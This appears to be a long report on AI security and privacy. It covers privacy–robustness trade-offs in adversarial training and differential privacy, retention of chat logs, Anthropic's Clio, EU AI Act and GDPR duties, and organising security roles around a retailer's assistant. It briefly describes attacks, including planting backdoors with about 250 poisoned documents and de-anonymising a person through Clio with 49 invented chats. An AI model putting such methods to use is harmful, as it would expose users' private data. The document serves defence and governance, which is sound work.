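Adversarial training therefore leaks more under the stronger attack too, but an engineer can avoid much of the extra leakage by choosing a better method. The AWP models also fitted their CIFAR-10 training images less closely (93.2% correct, compared with 99.2% for PGD), as Song and colleagues' explanation predicts. Song and colleagues had some success with a similar repair, adding a penalty that made the model treat original and altered faces more alike. The attack's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%, still well above the 55.9% for the ordinary model, and the model's accuracy on new faces fell by about two points.

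Adversarial training can even reduce leakage. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved this for a simple problem in which every feature averages +μ in one class and −μ in the other. If the alterations used in training are smaller than μ, they cancel part of the real difference between the classes. Quirks of the training examples then matter more, and the model leaks more than an ordinary one unless the training set is very small. If the alterations are twice μ, the model leaks less than an ordinary one. However, an alteration of 2μ can turn a typical example of one class into a typical example of the other, so, as Hayes concedes, the altered input arguably deserves a different label.

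Hayes also found less leakage with realistic alterations on CIFAR-10, but only with training sets of about 200 to 500 images. With more images, leakage fell for both kinds of model, and faster for the ordinary ones.

### Reconstructed faces

Adversarial training can also make a model more vulnerable to model inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct what a class of training images looked like. A face recognition model can rely on features that people can see, such as the shape of a nose, or on faint patterns that predict identity but mean nothing to a person. Small changes to the pixels easily disrupt the faint patterns, so adversarial training pushes the model towards the visible features, which an attacker needs to reconstruct a recognisable face.

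Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, tested this by reversing adversarial training, so that the model learned to rely on the faint patterns. The share of reconstructions that a separate classifier matched to the right person fell from 84% to 6.5%. The model remained accurate on normal photos but became easier to fool. They also found that three existing privacy defences had unintentionally made the same trade-off between privacy and resistance to being fooled.

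They also trained a model on photos with shuffled names, which forced it to memorise every photo because there was no pattern to learn. The attack failed against this model. Reducing memorisation therefore doesn't necessarily prevent model inversion, even though it helps against extraction and membership inference.

It is harder to say how much adversarial training itself helps the attacker. In Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, two classifiers judged the same reconstructed faces:

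| Model under attack | Matches according to an ordinary classifier | Matches according to an adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 67.6% | 93.4% |

Adversarial training appears to improve privacy when an ordinary classifier evaluates the reconstructions, but appears to make it much worse when an adversarially trained classifier does. Smith and colleagues don't treat either result as definitive. The adversarially trained classifier relies more on visible features, so its results may be closer to a person's judgement, but it may also be biased towards reconstructions from a model that resembles it.

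They also found that many privacy defences had worked well only against a fixed attack. Two simple changes to the attack raised its match rate against one defence, NegLS, from 10.5% to 69.2%. Across the defences they tested, resistance to altered images was a fairly good predictor of how well an attacker could reconstruct faces. All these results assume the attacker has the model's weights and a large collection of other face photos. Both papers come from the same laboratory, so independent confirmation would help.

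### Does differential privacy make models easier to fool?

DP-SGD protects privacy by limiting each record's influence on a model, but it can also make the model less robust to altered inputs. In the experiments of *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020), models trained this way were often more vulnerable to adversarial examples and to ordinary image corruption, although the conflict disappeared when the noise was very large.

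Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, offer an explanation. The noise leaves small random weights on features that have nothing to do with the correct answer. An attacker can exploit all of them at once, as in the attack on a linear classifier. In their analysis, the extra error under attack grows in proportion to

√T × d × σ

where T is the number of training steps, d the number of input features and σ the strength of the noise. Random steps partly cancel out, so each weight drifts by an amount proportional to √T, but the attacker can add up the drift across all d features. The proof covers small networks and simplified data, so it doesn't predict how much robustness a large model would lose.

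*Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models* (2022) reports that models trained with differential privacy can be as robust as ordinary ones, or more so, with a suitable clipping limit and learning rate. The settings that gave the best accuracy differed from those that gave the best robustness, so a developer who tunes only for accuracy may get a fragile model without noticing. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) reports that private training can hide the gradient, which makes a model look more robust than it is.

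Developers can combine private training with adversarial training, which trains the model on altered copies of the data. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that these copies take a lot of extra time and memory, and that the developer has to account for the privacy budget they use. If each copy of a patient's scan counted as a separate record, the patient would have much weaker protection. The developer can avoid this by averaging the gradients from all copies of a scan before clipping, so that the scan still counts once. *Augment then Smooth* (2023) combines private training with altered copies of the data to produce models with certified robustness.

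### Conversations kept to catch abuse

Deleting conversations quickly can destroy the evidence of an attack. Meta took 44 days to discover the breach of its support assistant, and a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the first two weeks of evidence by then. Some attacks cannot be detected from a single conversation. Anthropic detects companies that copy its models partly by comparing prompts across many accounts, which requires keeping those prompts or a description of them.

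Under terms published in 2025, OpenAI erased a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it, unless it needed the conversation for security or legal reasons. It also kept developers' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Anthropic likewise erased deleted Claude conversations within 30 days, but it could keep a conversation that its systems had flagged for up to two years, and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven years. If users allowed training on their chats, Anthropic could store them for up to five years. Both companies revise these terms, so the current versions may differ.

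Anthropic's terms limited how long it could keep flagged conversations, while OpenAI's general exception set no limit. But if a company keeps a classifier's score after the conversation is gone, neither the user nor the company can check whether the classifier was right.

A court can also override a deletion policy. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. The order came in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other publishers. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September. The order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI had not stored their text.

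A company can also sell the chats it stores. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that the company stored every exchange on its servers. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), citing California's attorney general, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to the user's profile. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only bidder disclosed before the auction had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it.

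The data for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. Whatever the purpose of those scores, a new owner could use them to pick out vulnerable people. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, and that Maryland's asked the court to change the terms of the auction. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to California's attorney general, the company's privacy policy had told users it did not sell personal information.

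### Clio: studying use without reading every chat

Anthropic's Clio is an attempt to learn from conversations without having staff read them. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which reports what people search for without revealing who searched. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) describes its main stages:

1. A model writes a short description of each chat, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
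2. Software groups similar descriptions.
3. The system drops groups with too few chats or users, for example fewer than 50 chats.
4. A model grades the summary of each remaining group from 1 to 5 for privacy, to catch personal details that slipped through.

With Clio, an analyst might learn that many people are asking for fake product reviews without having to read any of their chats. But the summary doesn't identify the accounts, so anyone who wants to ban them has to go back to the individual records. Clio's minimum group size also hides rare behaviour, and the most dangerous misuse may involve only one person. Clio therefore can't replace the classifiers that check individual conversations.

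Clio's privacy also depends on models following instructions, and these stages provide no mathematical limit like that of differential privacy. *CLIOPATRA* tries to extract private information from the summaries. An attacker could exploit the minimum group size by opening enough accounts to submit 49 invented chats similar to one that a particular person probably wrote. The resulting group of 50 could contain only one real user, and the summary might then describe that person. Removing names wouldn't help much, because the attacker already knows whose chat it is.

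### Measures that serve both aims

The retailer can avoid some of these conflicts by deciding what its security team needs to see. An alert for an assistant that looks up too many customers needs only a count, the account involved and the time. The retailer could keep those for a year and delete the text of ordinary chats after a month. Investigating a prompt injection requires the text, so the retailer could keep flagged chats for longer, let only a few investigators open them, and log each access. Some false alarms would still expose innocent customers' chats to those investigators, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable.

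Narrower access helps both security and privacy teams. If an AI assistant can retrieve only the current customer's orders, a successful prompt injection exposes less data, and so does an ordinary bug. If a company collects less data, there is also less that a thief could steal, that a court could order the company to preserve, or that the company could sell in bankruptcy.

Reducing memorisation protects people in the training data and can also limit poisoning, because memorisation and poisoning both depend on a few records having a lot of influence. Differential privacy limits that influence whether the record is a patient's scan or an attacker's document, but the limit weakens quickly as the attacker adds documents. With a privacy budget of 2 for each document, and ignoring δ, one poisoned document can make a harmful outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely. For 250 documents, the number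 Souly and colleagues needed to plant a simple backdoor, the maximum factor is e⁵⁰⁰, which is too large to offer any protection.

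## Who is responsible, in law and within an organisation?

The law gives most duties to companies and lets them decide which employees do the work. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the company that provides an AI system from the company that uses it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) distinguishes the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data from the suppliers that handle the data on its behalf. The data protection officer's job is the only one in this field that either law describes in detail.

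### The EU AI Act

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system must resist attempts by outsiders to change its use, outputs or performance. The article lists several attacks that AI security engineers work on, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". It doesn't mention prompt injection, but a hidden instruction in an email would probably be covered as an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

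Providers must have measures against these attacks "where appropriate". A provider can't promise immunity, so it will have to argue that its measures are appropriate to the risks.

High-risk systems are those put to sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets credit and marking exams, and those that form part of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the start of the duties to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

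A provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. For high-risk systems, the provider must meet Article 15, document the design and assess the system before release. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch for problems and report them to the provider. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless data protection law requires otherwise. A company that deletes all logs after 30 days would need to change that policy for a high-risk system, though it may not need to keep full transcripts.

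The retailer's assistant isn't high-risk if it only answers questions about parcels and returns, so Article 15 won't apply to it even after 2027. The retailer is probably still a provider, because it built the assistant around someone else's model and runs it under its own name. Its main duty for now is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If the retailer later adapts the assistant to rank job applicants, it will take on the duties of a high-risk provider, including those in Article 15.

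The company that trained the underlying model has separate legal duties, which began in August 2025. It must give companies that build on it enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them against attacks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on, which includes preventing theft of the model weights.

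### Duties under the GDPR

The GDPR already applies to the retailer's assistant, because the assistant handles customers' names, addresses and orders. The retailer is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. A supplier that runs the model on the retailer's behalf is usually a processor, which may use the data only as the retailer instructs. If the supplier also trains its own models on the chats, it becomes a controller for that use, because it is acting for its own purposes.

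Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default". The retailer has to consider privacy when it plans the assistant, and the default settings should use no more data than the task needs. If the assistant can answer a question from the delivery date alone, it shouldn't retrieve the whole order history. If a new use of data is likely to create a high risk for people, Article 35 requires a written impact assessment before that use begins.

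Article 32 of the GDPR requires security that suits the risk, including regular tests of whether the measures work. It applies to the assistant even though the AI Act's Article 15 doesn't. If a prompt injection can make the assistant reveal every customer's address, the retailer may have broken the GDPR, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect.

Article 33 of the GDPR gives the controller 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 generally requires the controller to tell them as well. Accidental disclosure counts as a breach even if no attacker is involved. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting it to high-risk breaches, so a company should check the current rule before writing it into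 a plan.

The 72 hours begin when a company becomes aware of a breach, so a company that took six weeks to notice one, as Meta did with its support assistant, could still notify the authority on time. But it might then have to explain why its security measures took so long to detect the problem.

### The data protection officer

The GDPR requires a data protection officer at public bodies, and at companies whose core business involves large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale use of sensitive data such as health records. The officer advises the organisation, checks whether it follows data protection law, and deals with the data protection authority.

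A company may not tell its data protection officer what conclusions to reach, or dismiss or penalise them for doing the job. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management and may have only those other duties that don't create a conflict of interest. In *X-FAB Dresden* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an officer has such a conflict if their other duties involve deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data.

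This makes the officer's job different from a privacy engineer's. A privacy engineer might design the system that deletes old transcripts, while the officer checks whether the company's data retention is lawful. If one person did both, they would be judging their own design. A CISO who also served as data protection officer would probably have the same problem, because CISOs often decide what to log and how long to keep it.

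### When is a model anonymous?

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. If a trained model counts as anonymous, its owner can store, copy and sell it without treating the weights as personal data. In *Opinion 28/2024*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that authorities should decide case by case.

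A model passes the Board's test only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about the people in its training data directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The Board suggests looking at how the developer selected and reduced the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference, model inversion and the extraction of training text.

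A good average result isn't enough to pass, because the model can still reproduce some people's exact contact details, as Maricato's study showed. A privacy engineer who wants to support a claim of anonymity should also record which attacks the team tried, how much effort it put in, and what the attacker knew.

Earlier in 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view. It argued in a discussion paper that language models don't store personal data, because they contain numerical relationships between tokens instead of records. That description of how models work is correct, but the conclusion is hard to reconcile with models that reproduce real addresses on request. The Board's approach depends more on what people can get out of a model than on how the model stores information.

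If the retailer's fine-tuned model isn't anonymous, a customer's deletion request may extend to the weights. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang and Groth, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the EU who work on machine learning systems or their legal compliance. Participants said they couldn't reliably carry a deletion through a whole system. They could remove a record from the main table, but traces remained in old datasets and in features calculated from the record. One engineer described retraining as "expensive or infeasible".

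### NIST's voluntary guidance

The United States has no direct federal equivalent of Article 15. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which is voluntary, applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It gives each of the framework's outcomes a priority from 1 to 3 and adds advice where AI makes a difference. For the other outcomes, it notes that standard cybersecurity practices apply.

According to National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026), the draft recommends naming a human owner for an AI system's actions and deciding who approves defensive measures that AI suggests. It also recommends putting AI-specific terms in contracts and including key suppliers in incident planning. A company could follow these recommendations without hiring anyone.

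The guidance is unfinished. Megas and colleagues published the preliminary draft in December 2025 and took comments until the end of January 2026. NIST planned to follow it with an "initial public draft" during 2026. It discussed the text at a workshop in January, which Megas, Cuthill and colleagues summarise in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. It then held three online working sessions in April and May. The roadmap in NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Working Session* (2026) includes the public draft, another workshop and a final version. As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have published the public draft.

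The project page is now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, so anyone looking for the next version will need that name. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a companion project on more detailed controls. The new label doesn't mean that the guidance covers a new kind of system.

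US banks get closer regulatory attention than most companies. The bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, including in customer service. The framework's headings include governance and accountability, privacy, cybersecurity, and risks from outside suppliers. An examiner is therefore likely to ask a bank with a chat assistant who is in charge of it.

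### Who has the job?

Large companies have begun to appoint heads of AI security. Coker (2026), in *Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations*, reports figures published in October 2026 by IANS, a research firm that serves security leaders, and the recruitment firm Artico Search:

| Annual revenue | Companies with a head of AI security | Companies where the CISO is primarily accountable for AI governance |
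|---|---|---|
| Over $10 billion | 65% | 7% |
| $1–10 billion | 9% | 11% |
| Under $1 billion | 6% | 26% |

Only 18% of the largest companies have made head of AI security a separate post. Another 47% have added it to an existing leadership role, so in nearly three-quarters of companies with such a head, that person also has another job. Artico Search recruits security executives, so it benefits when companies think they need more of them. The jump from 9% to 65% is also surprisingly steep, and Coker gives no sample sizes.

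The table's columns measure different things. A head of AI security protects AI systems from attack. Whoever is accountable for AI governance answers for how the company uses AI in general, including whether a use is lawful, fair and worth the risk. A head of AI security may well report to the CISO while someone else answers for governance, so the 7% figure doesn't mean that CISOs have lost control of AI security in large companies.

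It is less clear who that person is. Among the largest companies, the most common answer was a chief AI officer, at 22%. Across the three size groups, 14–19% of companies had no single accountable executive. If the categories don't overlap, more than half of the largest companies must have given the job to somebody other than the CISO or a chief AI officer. In each group, 43–48% of companies had no plans for a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI.

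### Does clear ownership help?

An earlier IANS survey suggests that security leaders are more confident when they know who is in charge. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports answers given by 113 CISOs in April and May 2026. Those with mature AI security programmes rated their current AI risk at 3.7 out of 10 on average, while those with immature programmes rated it at 7.8.

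The survey also compared CISOs who were optimistic about managing AI risk over the next two years with those who were pessimistic:

| What the CISO reported | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Senior leaders have a fair or good understanding of AI risk | 80% | 48% |
| Ownership of AI governance is clearly defined | 74% | 40% |
| The CISO controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| The security team is fully staffed | 41% | 9% |

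These figures show an association but can't establish its cause. Clear ownership may help a company manage its risks, or a well-run company may have both clear ownership and fewer risks. An optimistic CISO may also rate everything more favourably, including the board. The title of IANS's *AI Controls Reduce Risk. Organizational Readiness Builds Confidence* (2026) is a stronger claim than the survey can support, because nobody measured risk independently of the CISOs' opinions.

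The groups were also small. If each contained about 50 people, the true difference in clear ownership could plausibly be anywhere from about 16 to 52 points, compared with the 34 reported. Steve Martano, a partner at Artico Search, argues the survey is valuable because most data on AI risk comes from vendors. But CISOs have interests too, and one who says that confidence comes from controlling the budget may be hoping for a larger budget.

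Wang and Groth's interviews show how unclear ownership causes trouble. One participant's data team expected the legal department to review certain procedures, but "Legal thought we were controlling it". The two sides usually cooperated informally and began late, when changing the system was already expensive. In some organisations, one knowledgeable person translated between them and had a heavy workload as a result. A compliance specialist said that once a design had passed its first legal review, teams considered themselves "free to do whatever we want" until the next big review.

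The sample was small and leaned towards large companies, and all four legal and compliance staff worked in auditing, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are. They do suggest that a task can be left undone even when each person behaves reasonably, which is easy to prevent by writing down who is responsible for it.

### Three ways to organise the work

A company can put its AI security specialists in one central team, place them in product teams, or add AI duties to the jobs of its existing security and privacy staff. There seems to be no good study of which arrangement leads to fewer incidents, so the choice depends mostly on the company's size and what it builds.

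A central team can set common standards, share tools and learn from attacks across the company. Its members don't depend on a product manager for their next promotion, which makes it easier for them to delay an unsafe launch. But the team can't review every change. Suppose a company has four specialists and 40 AI products, each product changes its model, prompt or tools once a month, and a proper review takes one specialist two weeks. In 44 working weeks, the team can do 88 reviews, which covers fewer than one in five of the year's 480 changes.

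The team can still use its time well by reviewing the riskiest changes and building controls that every product uses. For example, it could build one service that checks a customer's identity before any assistant looks up an order. Forty product teams would then not each have to write the same check and risk getting it wrong.

A specialist inside a product team knows the system well and hears about changes before anyone builds them. This addresses one of the main complaints in Wang and Groth's study, where both technical and legal staff wanted to be involved earlier. But four specialists can join only four of the 40 teams. They may also lose touch with one another, and a specialist whose manager is judged on release dates will find it harder to object.

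Adding duties to existing jobs costs the least, and it suits AI incidents that begin with ordinary weaknesses, such as DeepSeek's open database. But existing staff may lack the time or, like many practitioners in the early surveys, the knowledge. A company also can't give every privacy task to its data protection officer, who has to stay out of decisions about how to use data.

The retailer has one important assistant, so it probably doesn't need a central AI security team. It could train an existing security engineer, give that person protected time for the assistant, and pay an outside red team to test it before major releases. A company with dozens of agents has more reason to build a central team and lend specialists to its riskiest products. A company that trains its own models will want security and privacy researchers close to the training work. OpenAI and Anthropic list their privacy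 research jobs under different departments, but wherever privacy engineers work, they need access to both the lawyers and the product engineers they have to persuade.

### The roles in SecMLOps

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SecMLOps*, offer one of the more detailed schemes for dividing the work. The name combines security with MLOps, the practice of building, releasing and maintaining machine learning models. The scheme has eight roles:

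| Role | Main security task |
|---|---|
| Business stakeholder | Sets security goals and policies |
| Solution architect | Models threats and designs the system |
| Data scientist | Trains models to be robust and private |
| Data engineer | Protects data as it enters and moves through the system |
| Software engineer | Writes secure code |
| DevOps engineer | Builds security into automated release and monitoring |
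| MLOps engineer | Coordinates the technical roles and runs the model |
| SecMLOps engineer | Tests and monitors security, and leads the response to incidents |

The scheme's main strength is that most of the security work stays with the people who build the system. The data engineer guards against poisoning while collecting data, and the architect considers attacks before choosing a model. The SecMLOps engineer has to lead when something goes wrong. The scheme combines specialists with security duties added to other roles, and would suit a company that trains its own models.

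The scheme fits the retailer less well. It has no role for an outside model supplier, although the supplier controls much of what the retailer's assistant does. It also has no privacy engineer or data protection officer. The other roles share the privacy tasks, and the SecMLOps engineer ensures compliance with regulations. That engineer would have little time to question whether the company should collect the data at all.

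The scheme also contradicts itself about what each role needs to know. In the summary of roles, the data engineer needs to know about attacks on machine learning and the data scientist about secure data collection. The longer descriptions reverse these, which makes more sense and suggests that someone swapped two entries in the summary. A company that copied the summary into its job descriptions would train each role in the other's specialism.

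Zhang and colleagues developed the scheme from a review of earlier work and applied it to a system that detects pedestrians. Their experiments concern attacks and the drawbacks of defences, so they do not show that eight roles work better than four. A small company could give several of the roles to one person.

### Dividing the work on the retailer's assistant

If the retailer buys its model, fine-tunes it, and is large enough to have all these staff, it could divide responsibility as follows. The product owner is the manager responsible for what the assistant does and whether it is worth the money.

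| Task | Who does it | Who has the final say | Who advises or checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the original model and protect its weights | Model supplier | Model supplier | CISO, through the contract |
| Decide what the assistant is for and which tools it gets | Product owner | Product owner, unless the CISO blocks a tool | AI security engineer, privacy engineer |
| Choose and clean the fine-tuning data | Machine learning team | Product owner | Privacy engineer |
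| Write the threat model and limit the tools' permissions | AI security engineer | CISO | Machine learning team |
| Keep customers' records, notes and stored answers separate | Machine learning team, to the privacy engineer's design | CISO | AI security engineer |
| Set retention periods for chats and logs | Privacy engineer | Product owner for chats, CISO for security logs | Data protection officer |
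| Write the impact assessment | Privacy engineer | Product owner | Data protection officer |
| Test for attacks and watch for them after release | AI security engineer | CISO | Outside red team |
| Approve the launch | Product owner prepares the request | Product owner and CISO together | Data protection officer |

The product owner has the final say on the assistant's purpose because someone has to weigh its benefits against its risks, and the security staff aren't accountable for sales or customer service. But the CISO can block a tool or a launch, because a product owner who could overrule every security objection would have too much reason to do so. If the two can't agree, the chief executive has to decide, and should record the decision in writing.

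The data protection officer has no final say over anything in the table, which protects the officer's independence. An officer who had approved the retention periods would have trouble later telling the authority that they were too long. The officer influences decisions through direct access to senior management and through written advice. If the company ignored that advice, it would have to explain why.

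The retailer can direct the supplier only through the contract, so the contract should specify whether the supplier may train on customers' chats, how long it may keep them, how it must announce changes to the model, and how quickly it must report a breach. A new version of the model can change how the assistant reacts to hostile text, so the AI security engineer should repeat the tests before the retailer switches to it.

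### One customer sees another's record

Suppose the retailer starts storing answers to common questions at 6:00 on Monday evening to save money, but a programmer forgets to record which customer each answer belongs to. At 9:10 on Tuesday morning, a customer asks where her parcel is and receives a stranger's name, address and order. She tells the support desk, which calls the AI security engineer on duty at 9:30.

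At 9:40, the engineer contains the problem by switching off the stored answers and the order-lookup tool. The assistant can still explain the returns policy. The engineer saves the logs and a copy of the stored answers before anything overwrites them, and tells the CISO, the privacy engineer, the data protection officer and the product owner.

She must be able to do this without asking permission. The logs later show that 180 customers received someone else's details in less than 16 hours, or between 11 and 12 an hour. At that rate, waiting three hours for the product owner to leave a meeting would have exposed the details of about 35 more customers. The real number would probably have been much higher, because the average includes the night, when people shop less. An unnecessary shutdown would have annoyed some customers and given the retailer's support staff a few hours of extra work.

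At 10:30, the privacy engineer confirms from the logs that the assistant sent real customers' details to strangers. The 72 hours start at about this point, because the European Data Protection Board's guidance treats a controller as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data. The retailer may investigate briefly first, but it can't postpone the deadline by refusing to look. It now has until about 10:30 on Friday.

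By Tuesday afternoon, the privacy engineer has found that the stored answers contained the names, addresses and orders of 60 people. The retailer has to judge whether this is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The data protection officer advises in writing, and the CISO decides for the company. The product owner supplies facts but doesn't decide, because he would have to explain the bad publicity. The CISO also has a stake in the outcome, so if she rejects the advice, the officer can go straight to the chief executive.

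In this case, the retailer should notify. Strangers now have 60 people's home addresses, and one of those people may be hiding from a violent former partner. Some of the orders may reveal an illness or a pregnancy. The officer will probably advise telling all 60 people as well, since the retailer can't easily tell who faces a high risk. If the assistant had revealed only that an unnamed customer's parcel would arrive on Thursday, the retailer could reasonably have decided not to notify anyone. It would still have to record the breach and the reasons for its decision.

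The officer sends the authority a notification describing what happened, roughly how many people it affected, the likely consequences and what the retailer has done about them. The retailer can send further details later, so it doesn't need to finish its investigation first and shouldn't wait until Saturday to get an exact count.

The timing would differ if the fault were on the supplier's servers. As a processor, the supplier would have to tell the retailer without undue delay, and the retailer's 72 hours would normally start when it received that notice. "Undue delay" is open to interpretation, so the contract could set a limit of 24 hours. The retailer's engineer would also need a way to disconnect the supplier immediately and a contact who could provide the supplier's logs.

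Many companies have not yet settled such arrangements. In May 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work, along with updating NIST's general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents.

Restarting the assistant should take more people than stopping it. The machine learning team deletes the faulty stored answers and labels every new one with the customer's identity from the login system. The AI security engineer then signs in with two test accounts, asks the same questions from each, and tries to get the assistant to reveal one account's orders to the other. The privacy engineer checks that no old answers remain in backups that the software might reload.

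The CISO approves the restart once both engineers have confirmed their results in writing. The product owner decides whether the feature is still worth having, since storing answers may save too little money to justify the trouble. If he wants it back, the retailer can restore order lookups and run them for a day before storing any answers. It should store answers only to questions that should get the same reply for every customer, such as how to return a pair of shoes.
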